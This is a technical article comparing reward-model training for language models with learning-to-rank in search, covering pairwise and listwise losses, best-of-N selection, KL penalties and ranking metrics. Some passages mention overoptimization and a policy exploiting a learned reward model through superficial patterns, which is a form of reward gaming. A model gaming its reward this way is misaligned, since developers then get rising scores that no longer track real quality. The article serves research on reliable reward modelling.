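# Reward models and learning to rank

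## What reward models and search rankers have in common

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score meant to track how good the response is. Developers use these scores to improve language models at things no simple test can check, like the tone of an apology or the usefulness of a summary. Researchers call the language model being improved the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and use "true reward" for the quality the score is meant to track.

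Search engines have long had a component similar to a reward model, called a ranker. It takes a query and a document and returns a relevance score, and the engine sorts documents by that score. Learning to rank is the branch of information retrieval that trains rankers from examples. If the query is replaced with a prompt and the document with a response, the two problems look nearly the same. Reward-model researchers are now debating questions that search researchers debated first: whether to train on pairs of items or whole lists, whether mistakes near the top deserve extra weight, and which metric to trust.

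### Training on comparisons

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic pipeline in three steps. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. For InstructGPT, the model that established this pipeline, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 in the final step.

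The reward model usually starts life as a language model itself. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single score, r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. To fit that score to human choices they need a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and treats each comparison as a noisy reading of those strengths:

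P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these probabilities. The formula alone therefore does not make scores on different prompts comparable.

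Training then maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the choices people actually made. For one pair the loss, as Lambert derives it, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, and about 3.05 when it trails by three. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs in the wrong order and very little for pairs already in the right order by a wide margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so two excellent responses one point apart contribute the same amount as two terrible responses one point apart. Much of the dispute over pairwise training comes from this fact.

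The loss also doesn't account for how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Most developers reduce ratings to a winner and a loser before training. In Llama 2, Meta tried to keep some of this information by adding a term to the loss that required a larger score gap where annotators had reported a stronger preference. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

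Annotators sometimes rank more than two responses. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the developers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by averaging all the pairs from one prompt into a single update. Another option is to fit the whole ranking directly with the Plackett-Luce extension of Bradley-Terry.

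### Two uses of the scores

The simpler use is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples N responses from the policy, scores each one and returns the response with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give "reranking" as another name for this procedure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and a search engine does the same with a batch of candidate documents. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which do extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the winning responses, typically choosing from 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Lambert reserves the name rejection sampling for this variant.

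Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed far enough, this produces overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The usual safeguard is a penalty on distance from the starting point. The policy is then supposed to maximize

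average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the starting model did. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability under the starting model is multiplied by e^(score/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Training only approximates this solution.

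Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of responses, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the standard formula for the KL distance, log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives about 1.8 for choosing among 16 responses and about 5.9 for choosing among 1,000. Because the distance grows roughly with the logarithm of N, large shifts require many more samples. The formula also lets researchers plot best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same axis, although Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved further in KL than best-of-N, both to gain true reward and before starting to lose it.

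The penalty's benefit is less clear than its popularity suggests. In the same experiments, adding it raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the score from the larger "gold" reward model that stood in for true reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes removing the KL term from the reasoning stage of training to speed up improvement. But that stage relied on right-or-wrong rewards, which are probably harder to exploit than a learned score.

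### Learned scores beside checks and rubrics

Learned reward models were the centre of this process when ChatGPT appeared. By 2026 they share the work with two other sources of reward.

When a program can check an answer, developers generally use that check to set the reward, which is often just 1 or 0. The program can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run code against test cases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a trade-off between checkable rewards, which are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, and preference-based reward models, which apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque.

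Many developers now write rubrics for open-ended tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check one by one. A second language model, acting as judge, marks a response on each criterion, and the training code combines the marks into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out a drawback of this method, which is that it depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

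Laboratories have drawn different conclusions from this. DeepSeek has given up the conventional scalar reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases where tasks are easy to verify, and elsewhere rubrics with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an evaluation before giving a score. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. *GLM-5* describes combining learned reward models, generative judges and rules. It reports that learned reward models were efficient and low in variance but easier for the policy to exploit through superficial patterns. Generative judges were harder to exploit but gave noisier scores, and rules were precise but covered only what a rule can express. StepFun, another Chinese developer, uses a generative judge that compares each response with a fixed reference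 response. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports training that judge on preference pairs with the log-sigmoid loss given above.

Calling the scalar model obsolete would be premature. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists consistently beat scalar reward models, but Lambert observes that generative judges tend to trail trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. A method can produce better training results and still score worse on benchmarks, which is one reason to care about what the benchmarks measure.

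A rubric total, like a reward model's score, is one number per response, so the same questions arise about how it orders responses and how far apart it places them. Right-or-wrong checks differ more, because all correct answers get the same score.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise

Learning to rank divides its training methods by how many items the loss takes in at a time.

A pointwise loss penalizes a ranker for wrongly predicting a single document's label, such as relevant or irrelevant. The ranker sorts the documents afterwards. The counterpart for language models is the outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a single response reaches the correct answer and needs no second response for comparison.

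A pairwise loss takes two documents for the same query and penalizes the ranker for ranking the worse one higher. The Bradley-Terry loss is pairwise in this sense.

A listwise loss is computed over all the documents for a query together, so the penalty for a mistake can depend on its position in the list. Search researchers adopted listwise losses without entirely abandoning pairwise ones. The 2025 survey *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* cites both *Learning to Rank: From Pairwise Approach to Listwise Approach* and *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*.

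Recent work on search also uses "pointwise," "pairwise" and "listwise" to describe a model's input. *JointRank* (2025) classifies rankers by how many documents the model takes as input at once, regardless of its training loss. The standard reward model is pointwise in this sense because it scores each response separately, even though its training loss is pairwise. StepFun's judge, which takes a response and a reference together, is pairwise in both its input and its training loss. From here on, these terms refer to the training loss.

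### Measuring an ordering

The most common test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs it orders correctly. Random guessing gets 50%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as correct only when the preferred response receives a strictly higher score. In its pairs, both responses are good but only one suits the particular user, and the best model tested scored 75.94%.

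Kendall's tau is closely related to pairwise accuracy. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, all divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for a perfectly ordered one. If no items tie, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two measures contain the same information about a single list.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the standard metric in search, is top-weighted, meaning that mistakes near the top of the list count for more. Each item has a gain based on its true grade, commonly 2^grade − 1. Dividing each gain by log₂(position + 1) makes an item contribute less the further down the ranker puts it. The sum of these discounted gains is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). NDCG is the DCG divided by the DCG of the perfect ordering, so its maximum is 1.

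Suppose a policy writes five responses whose true grades are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with gains of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. Two reward models rank them, and each makes only one mistake: the first swaps the best two responses, and the second swaps the worst two.

| Position | Divide gain by | Perfect order | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 15.000 | 7.000 | 15.000 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 4.417 | 9.464 | 4.417 |
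| 3 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 2.322 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.387 |
| DCG | | 21.347 | 18.395 | 21.303 |
| NDCG | | 1.000 | 0.862 | 0.998 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 10/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each model misorders one pair in ten, so the two have the same pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau, but their NDCG scores differ. In best-of-5 sampling, the user gets a grade-3 response from the model that swapped the top two responses and a grade-4 response from the other.

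However, the size of the NDCG gap depends heavily on the convention used for the gain. If the gain is simply the grade, the same two mistakes give 0.950 and 0.994 instead of 0.862 and 0.998. The exponential gain assumes that the step from good to excellent is worth much more than the step from terrible to poor. That may well be right for a given application, but the metric provides no evidence for it.

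### Where the analogy with search fails

A search engine ranks documents that already exist, and a bad ranking annoys the user but does not change the documents. A policy in training keeps writing new responses and is adjusted according to their scores, so it will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. Search has a milder version of this problem, because some site owners write pages to climb the rankings, but the standard test collections hold the documents fixed. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore some evidence of how well it can score the policy that wrote them, but weaker evidence for the policy that training will eventually produce.

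People also use search results differently from best-of-N output. They scan down a page and may open several links, which NDCG's gradual discount roughly describes. Best-of-N delivers one response and discards the rest. In the example above, swapping the second and third responses would lower NDCG to 0.975, but the user of best-of-5 would receive the same response. Reinforcement learning differs from search in the opposite direction, because it can also learn from low-scoring responses. In its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* samples 32 responses to each prompt and uses both the low and high scorers in the update.

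The last difference is that reinforcement learning needs the scores themselves, whereas a search engine or best-of-N can discard them after sorting. *GLM-5* adopts its update rule from an algorithm called GRPO. The rule gives each response an advantage, which is its score minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

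If a reward model gives three responses scores of 3, 2.9 and 0, their advantages are about 0.74, 0.67 and −1.41, so training promotes the middle response almost as strongly as the best one. If another reward model scores the same responses 3, 0.1 and 0, the order and any metric that depends only on it stay the same, but the advantages become about 1.41, −0.67 and −0.74, and training suppresses the middle response. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a uniform stretch of all the scores but doesn't correct for uneven gaps like these. The KL-penalized objective is also sensitive to spacing, because a one-point lead multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(1/β).

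### Three positions

Researchers hold three broad views on what reward modeling should take from search. Some think pairwise training is enough, because a model that learns from good comparisons to order pairs correctly will also rank the best responses correctly, and a cleverer loss adds little. Others object that pairwise training treats all mistakes alike and so neglects differences among the best responses, which selection depends on. They propose listwise or top-weighted losses instead. A third group holds that accurate ordering alone does not make a good reward model, because reinforcement learning also depends on how widely the scores spread over the responses the policy produces.

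## The case that pairwise training is enough

The strongest defence of pairwise training is mathematical. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, minimizing the usual pairwise loss recovers the true reward. A reward model that has recovered the true reward ranks every response correctly, including the best ones, so giving extra weight to the top of the ranking would not improve it.

### Recovering the true reward

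Take a prompt with two responses, A and B, and let p be the share of annotators who prefer A. Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. Averaged over annotators, the loss on this pair is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. This is negative when the predicted probability σ(d) is below p and positive when σ(d) is above p, so the loss has exactly one minimum, at σ(d) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p equals σ(r*(A) − r*(B)), where r* is the true reward, so d = r*(A) − r*(B) at the minimum.

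The full training loss adds up one such term for every pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. The true reward minimizes every term at once, so the terms don't have to be traded off against each other, and any other minimizer has to match the true reward difference on every pair that annotators compared. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, adding these differences along the links gives the true difference between any two responses. The learned score can then differ from the true reward only by a constant for that prompt, which doesn't change how the responses rank.

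Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the weights on the terms don't affect the final ranking either. A developer could multiply the loss by 100 for pairs of excellent responses and leave the rest alone, and the minimum would stay where it was. This is the hardest point for proponents of a top-weighted loss to answer.

In practice, data is limited. If the two best responses have true rewards of 3 and 2.9, about 52.5% of annotators will prefer the better one. The loss is still lowest when the model reproduces that gap of 0.1, but it would take roughly 1,500 comparisons of this pair to tell 52.5% from an even split at the 95% confidence level.

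Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a more general result that does not assume the data follow a Bradley-Terry model. For any set of comparisons, the expected loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities by this measure, and recovers those probabilities exactly if they fit the Bradley-Terry form.

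A practical objection is that real datasets rarely compare a response with more than one other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with public chatbot arenas, where more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 language models. A preference dataset with N responses often contains only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. Estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

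A reward model scores every response with the same network, so a comparison between two responses also carries information about similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a network reading fixed embeddings (numerical summaries of prompt and response), the learned score differences converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly across the embeddings. The guarantee is stronger when the compared responses are fairly close in reward, because a lopsided comparison gives little information about the size of the gap.

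### Selection needs only the order

A second argument requires less of the reward model, because in best-of-N any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same response as the true reward. Sun and colleagues call the corresponding requirement order consistency, meaning that the learned scores must put any two responses in the same order as the true rewards do. The Bradley-Terry loss is a harder objective because it also trains the model to match the probability of each preference.

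Annotators' labels give only a noisy version of the true order. The paper assumes that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are closer in true reward, and shows that a model agreeing closely enough with such annotators must also agree with the true order most of the time. The guarantee is loose. With one reasonable choice of constants, it ensures the correct order on no more than about 70% of pairs, even when the model matches the annotators on 99.5% of pairs and the annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. In one of the paper's worked examples, annotators label only 67.5% of pairs correctly. The result therefore supports training reward models to get the order right, but gives little indication of how well a model trained on real annotations will do.

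If only order matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is just one option. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair into a positive example (the winner) and a negative one (the loser), then training an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers without seeing which responses were paired. In learning-to-rank terms, this is a pointwise loss. The classifier's output before it is converted to a probability serves as the reward. This works because a better response has a better chance of beating a random opponent, so sorting by that chance gives the same order as sorting by true reward.

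The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs. Open-source reward models replaced human annotators, and the responses came from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each, on Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" prompts. The researchers trained small reward models on embeddings and measured how much best-of-500 improved the response. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, including at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

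These results only partly support the pairwise position. A loss that uses neither list positions nor even pairs was good enough to pick winners from 500 candidates. But Bradley-Terry lost to a cruder method at the noise levels that are probably most common, which is a problem for the view that recovering the true reward in the limit is enough. The evaluation also used only best-of-N, where order is sufficient, because reinforcement learning would have required too many resources across so many setups.

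### Breaking rankings into pairs

Developers usually train on pairs even when annotators rank several responses at once, though a ranking seems to give information that pairs would lose. They split each ranking into all its pairs and apply the pairwise loss to them, as InstructGPT's developers did. Researchers call this rank-breaking.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, rank-breaking introduces no bias. A Plackett-Luce ranking can be generated by adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each response's true reward, then sorting. Whether A ranks above B depends only on the noisy values of A and B. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic curve, the same curve used in the Bradley-Terry formula. Every pair taken from the ranking therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same true rewards, and the recovery argument above applies unchanged. Pairs that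 include the same response share its noise, so six pairs from one ranking of four give a developer less information than six separate comparisons would.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting the full ranking with fitting its pairs, for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. Both estimates converge to the true reward, but the full-ranking estimate has smaller variance in large samples, so it needs fewer rankings to reach the same precision.

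How much smaller? For K responses of equal quality, a short calculation gives the variance of the rank-broken estimate divided by that of the full-ranking estimate:

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

The ratio is 1.04 for rankings of three, 1.06 for four and 1.14 for nine, and it approaches 4/3 as rankings grow longer. At InstructGPT's ranking lengths, breaking the rankings into pairs reduced precision about as much as discarding 6% to 12% of the rankings. The exact figures change when the responses differ in quality, but this is a modest reduction in exchange for a simpler loss.

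Collecting longer rankings is a separate matter from how to fit them, and here the theory favours length. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) finds that learning the order of the top m items, instead of just the winner, can make learning m times as efficient. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study a learner that chooses which responses to show an annotator in each round and receives a ranking of them. They bound the learner's regret, the true reward lost by picking its favourite response instead of the best one. With T rounds, K responses per round and d features, the main term of the bound is proportional to

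d / √(KT)

If annotators rank eight items in each round instead of comparing two, the bound is halved for the same number of rounds, but each round takes more work.

Lee and colleagues' rank-broken version has the same main term, provided K is small relative to the number of features, as it normally is for language models. In simulations with 100 candidate responses per prompt, it also had lower final regret than the version that fits full rankings. They attribute this to the step that chooses which responses to show, which has to approximate an average over possible orderings with full rankings but can be computed exactly with pairs. The result supports rank-breaking as a practical method, but it is not evidence that the pairwise loss extracts more from a given ranking.

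All of these gains depend on annotators behaving as the Plackett-Luce model describes, which is doubtful for long rankings. The model treats a ranking of nine responses as eight successive choices, each made with equal care, but an annotator ordering the sixth- and seventh-best responses may be close to guessing. If so, the lower ranks contain less information than the model assumes, and the full-ranking loss relies on the model more heavily than the pairwise loss does. There is little practical evidence so far to counter this concern. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between the two losses on matched rankings in a small robotics experiment.

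### Ratings against comparisons on the same data

Another way to test whether the pairwise loss discards something important is to compare it with training on absolute ratings. Most such comparisons are hard to interpret because the two methods use different datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by collecting both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated each response in a pair on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly, from "slightly better" to "much better". The team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which left 6,766 for training.

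They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into several reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The regression model learned to predict the helpfulness rating directly. The "margin" loss is the one Meta used in Llama 2. The "scaled" loss multiplies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

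| Training method | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons does not matter much, as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded, including the strength of the preference in comparisons. Extrapolating the weights of their best model raised its score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time. Reinforcement learning against that model raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 85.0, so whatever pairwise losses neglect did not prevent a large improvement in the policy.

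Comparisons also capture differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. Among pairs in the data whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference 45.5% of the time. Many of these differences are presumably between two good responses.

The Chat-Hard results support this position less well. In that category, which compares good responses with great ones, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss trailed regression by almost four points, a wider gap than it showed overall. Scaling, which gives more weight to lopsided pairs, recovered most of the difference. That would be an unlikely remedy if the problem were neglect of the top responses, so the shortfall seems to come from ignoring preference strength rather than position in the ranking. This reading is tentative because it rests on one dataset and differences of a few points.

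### The assumptions that carry the argument

The recovery argument needs enough data, a model with enough capacity, and preferences that really follow Bradley-Terry.

Pairwise training needs the right kind of comparisons as well as enough of them. Pukdee and colleagues show that accuracy depends on how far apart the true rewards are and on connectivity, their term for how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter at test time. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all the models on UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. Two datasets that emphasize safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had smaller score gaps but much better connectivity to the test data, and reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82.2%.

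Poor coverage can be worse than a small loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons the dataset contains. Their convergence result guarantees accuracy only for the kinds of difference that the data cover. A response unlike anything annotators compared can get a badly inflated score, and picking the highest score tends to select such responses. Their remedy is pessimism, which marks down responses that the data represent poorly. Comparisons among the very best responses are often scarce too, so coverage is often weakest among the responses that selection has to choose between.

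The assumption about preferences can fail in more than one way. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits whenever a dataset's winning and losing responses are drawn independently for each prompt. It may not fit when a developer creates the winner by editing the loser, a common way to make synthetic pairs. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that comparisons may not determine the best policy if the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities is unknown, even with only two candidates for it. The same is true if annotators always choose the better response, because their choices then reveal only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. Best-of-N needs only the order, but a policy that has to weigh a safe outcome against a gamble also needs the distances.

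When Bradley-Terry fails, the fitted ranking can depend on how the pairs are weighted. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but 95% prefer B to C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three figures. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 1.06 and B about 1.43, which puts B first even though most people prefer A to either alternative. If the A–B comparison counts more than 3.5 times as much as each of the others, A comes first. Someone who cares about average win rate would put B first under any weighting. The weighting therefore decides which response best-of-N returns. A model without the capacity to represent the true reward has to make the same kind of compromise between pairs.

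## The case that pairwise training neglects the best responses

The recovery argument describes what pairwise training would achieve with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Real reward models don't reach that point and still make mistakes. Critics of pairwise training argue that too many of these mistakes fall among the best responses, where comparisons are rare, labels are noisy, and the loss gives no extra weight to getting the order right.

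### Few comparisons and noisy labels

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses to a prompt. Only 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs (0.9%) are between two of the ten best responses. Another 900 are between a top-ten response and one of the other ninety, and the remaining 4,005 are between two of the other ninety. A developer who picks pairs at random therefore gets, on average, 89 comparisons among the weaker ninety for every one within the top ten.

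The scarcity affects only how well the model distinguishes among strong responses, because the 900 mixed pairs teach it to tell strong responses from weak ones. Distinctions among strong responses matter more as N grows, because the model has to choose between strong candidates more often. In best-of-4, only about 5% of prompts produce two or more candidates from the policy's top tenth, compared with 99% in best-of-64.

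The few comparisons at the top are also less informative about which response is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better is roughly 15 divided by the square of the gap in true reward, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Gaps at the top tend to be small. If true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, and annotators would pick the better one 76% of the time at that gap. Two responses from the top tenth differ by only 0.43 on average, and annotators would pick the better one 61% of the time.

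Subjective tasks make this worse. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for role-playing, gives the example of three language models continuing a conversation between two characters from the manga *Naruto*. The responses differ, but it is hard to say which is best. Katkuri and colleagues suggest that such subtle differences are one reason developers ask people for pairwise choices instead of full rankings.

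However, neighbouring responses are closer together in the middle of the ranking than at the top. On the same bell curve, the best two of 100 responses are about 0.36 standard deviations apart on average, while the 50th and 51st are only about 0.025 apart. A reward model will make more mistakes between neighbours in the middle, but those mistakes rarely affect which response best-of-100 picks.

### What the gradient does with close pairs

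The common complaint that the pairwise loss treats every pair alike is true of the weight each pair has in the loss, but not of the pair's effect on training. Fang and colleagues object that the loss applies the same "optimization granularity" to all pairs, however large the difference in quality. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) makes a similar criticism of early pairwise search rankers.

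Let d be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. For a single label, p is 1, so the slope of the loss derived earlier, σ(d) − p, becomes −(1 − σ(d)).

Each label therefore pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite label.

| Lead of the chosen response | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 |
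| 1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

When the model scores two excellent responses equally, a label on that pair changes the gap between their scores about ten times as much as a label on a pair already three points apart in the right order. So if anything, the loss concentrates on close pairs once the model has separated the easy ones.

The labels on a close pair largely cancel out. If 52.5% of annotators prefer A to B and the model scores them equally, 52.5% of labels push towards A with strength 0.5 and 47.5% push towards B with the same strength. The average push is 0.025 towards A, a twentieth of the push from a single label. For a pair with a true gap of three, the average push from the same starting point is 0.45, or 18 times as much. With one label per pair, as in most preference datasets, the order of two excellent responses depends mostly on what the model has learned from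 other pairs.

There is an exception to the claim that close pairs get strong updates. The derivative above is for the score gap, but training changes the network's weights, and the size of that change also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that for the final linear layer the size of the update is exactly

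(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

where h is the network's internal state at the end of the response. They derive a similar upper bound for the rest of the network. Two nearly identical programs, one with a fatal bug, can therefore produce a weak update even when the model prefers the broken one. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the most similar representations and the smallest average gradients.

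The proposed remedy, NormBT, gives more weight to pairs with similar representations. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 80,000 comparisons, it raised reasoning accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9%. In best-of-N tests with a smaller model and up to 402 candidates, NormBT also picked better responses than the ordinary loss, as judged by a larger reward model. But the gain did not extend to Chat-Hard, a category of trick questions and subtly different responses, where accuracy changed by less than one point in all four main comparisons. Pairwise training evidently neglects some pairs that look alike, but these need not be pairs of excellent responses, since a correct program and a broken one can look alike and still differ greatly in quality.

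### Trading errors off

The argument from capacity applies when a model cannot fit every pair, so improving its scores on some pairs makes them worse on others. Suppose the model ranks a pair of top responses correctly by half a point, and three weaker pairs correctly by one point each. A change in the weights reverses the top pair, so that the better response trails by half a point, and widens the other three leads to two points. The loss rises by 0.50 on the top pair and falls by 0.56 on the other three combined. Training would therefore favour this change, although it corrects no errors and introduces one at the top.

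Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, gives an example with whole rankings. There are seven good items and seven bad ones, and the learner can choose between only two scoring functions:

| Function | Ranking, best score first | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairwise logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 good, 5 bad, 5 good, 2 bad | 25 of 49 | 34.34 |
| Second | 2 bad, 5 good, 5 bad, 2 good | 24 of 49 | 34.09 |

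The pairwise loss selects the second function, which puts two bad items first. If these were responses to a prompt, best-of-14 would return a bad one under the second function and a good one under the first. Rudin's alternative penalizes bad items more heavily when they outrank many good ones. With the logistic loss, it selects the first function only once that penalty rises as the seventh power, so a mild emphasis on the top would not have been enough.

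This example is deliberately extreme, since almost any real model could represent a better ranking than either of these. Experiments would be needed to show how often such conflicts arise in reward models with billions of parameters. Limited data can create similar conflicts, because developers use regularization and early stopping to prevent a large model from fitting every label.

### The precedent from search

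Search researchers encountered this problem with RankNet, a neural ranker that used the same logistic pairwise loss as today's reward models. In 2006 its developers illustrated the problem in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le) with a query that has two relevant documents among 100, ranked first and last. This ranking has 98 pairwise errors, because 98 irrelevant documents outrank the second relevant one. If training moves the relevant documents to second and third place, only two errors remain, but the top result is now irrelevant.

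When one relevant document is just below the top of a ranking and another is far down, Burges and his colleagues argued, a ranker with limited capacity should make the small change that returns the first to the top before the large change needed to lift the second. RankNet does the reverse. Its push on a document grows with the number of pairwise errors the document is involved in, so a relevant document near the bottom gets the strongest push (Burges, 2010, *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*). The group's replacement, LambdaRank, scales each pair's push by how much swapping the two documents would change NDCG.

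The experiments gave some support to the capacity argument. On data from a commercial search engine, with 10,000 training queries, a linear LambdaRank model matched a two-layer RankNet on NDCG over the longer lists of results, so the better objective made up for the weaker model. LambdaRank also did clearly better on artificial data. On an intranet collection with only 400 queries, its advantage was not statistically significant, and was even smaller for two-layer networks.

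Burges and colleagues also acknowledged that RankNet was "still very effective at optimizing NDCG" if they saved the model after each pass through the data and kept the version with the best validation NDCG. Reward-model developers could similarly choose the checkpoint that performs best in best-of-N, which would take little effort to try before changing the loss.

Rudin proposed the P-norm push because people often use only the top of a list. A film enthusiast looks at the first few recommendations and may never see the rest. The method gives up some overall pairwise accuracy to improve the top of the list, and the user sets how much. Rudin and colleagues later applied it to prioritizing manhole repairs in New York City.

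Rudin's generalization bound, which limits how much worse a ranker can do on new data than on its training data, indicates that algorithms need more examples when they concentrate on a small part of the list. This weakens the case for top-weighted losses, because the shortage of top pairs that makes the ordinary loss unreliable also makes it harder to learn from those pairs alone. Giving 45 noisy comparisons more weight doesn't make them less noisy, but collecting more comparisons among strong responses would address the shortage directly.

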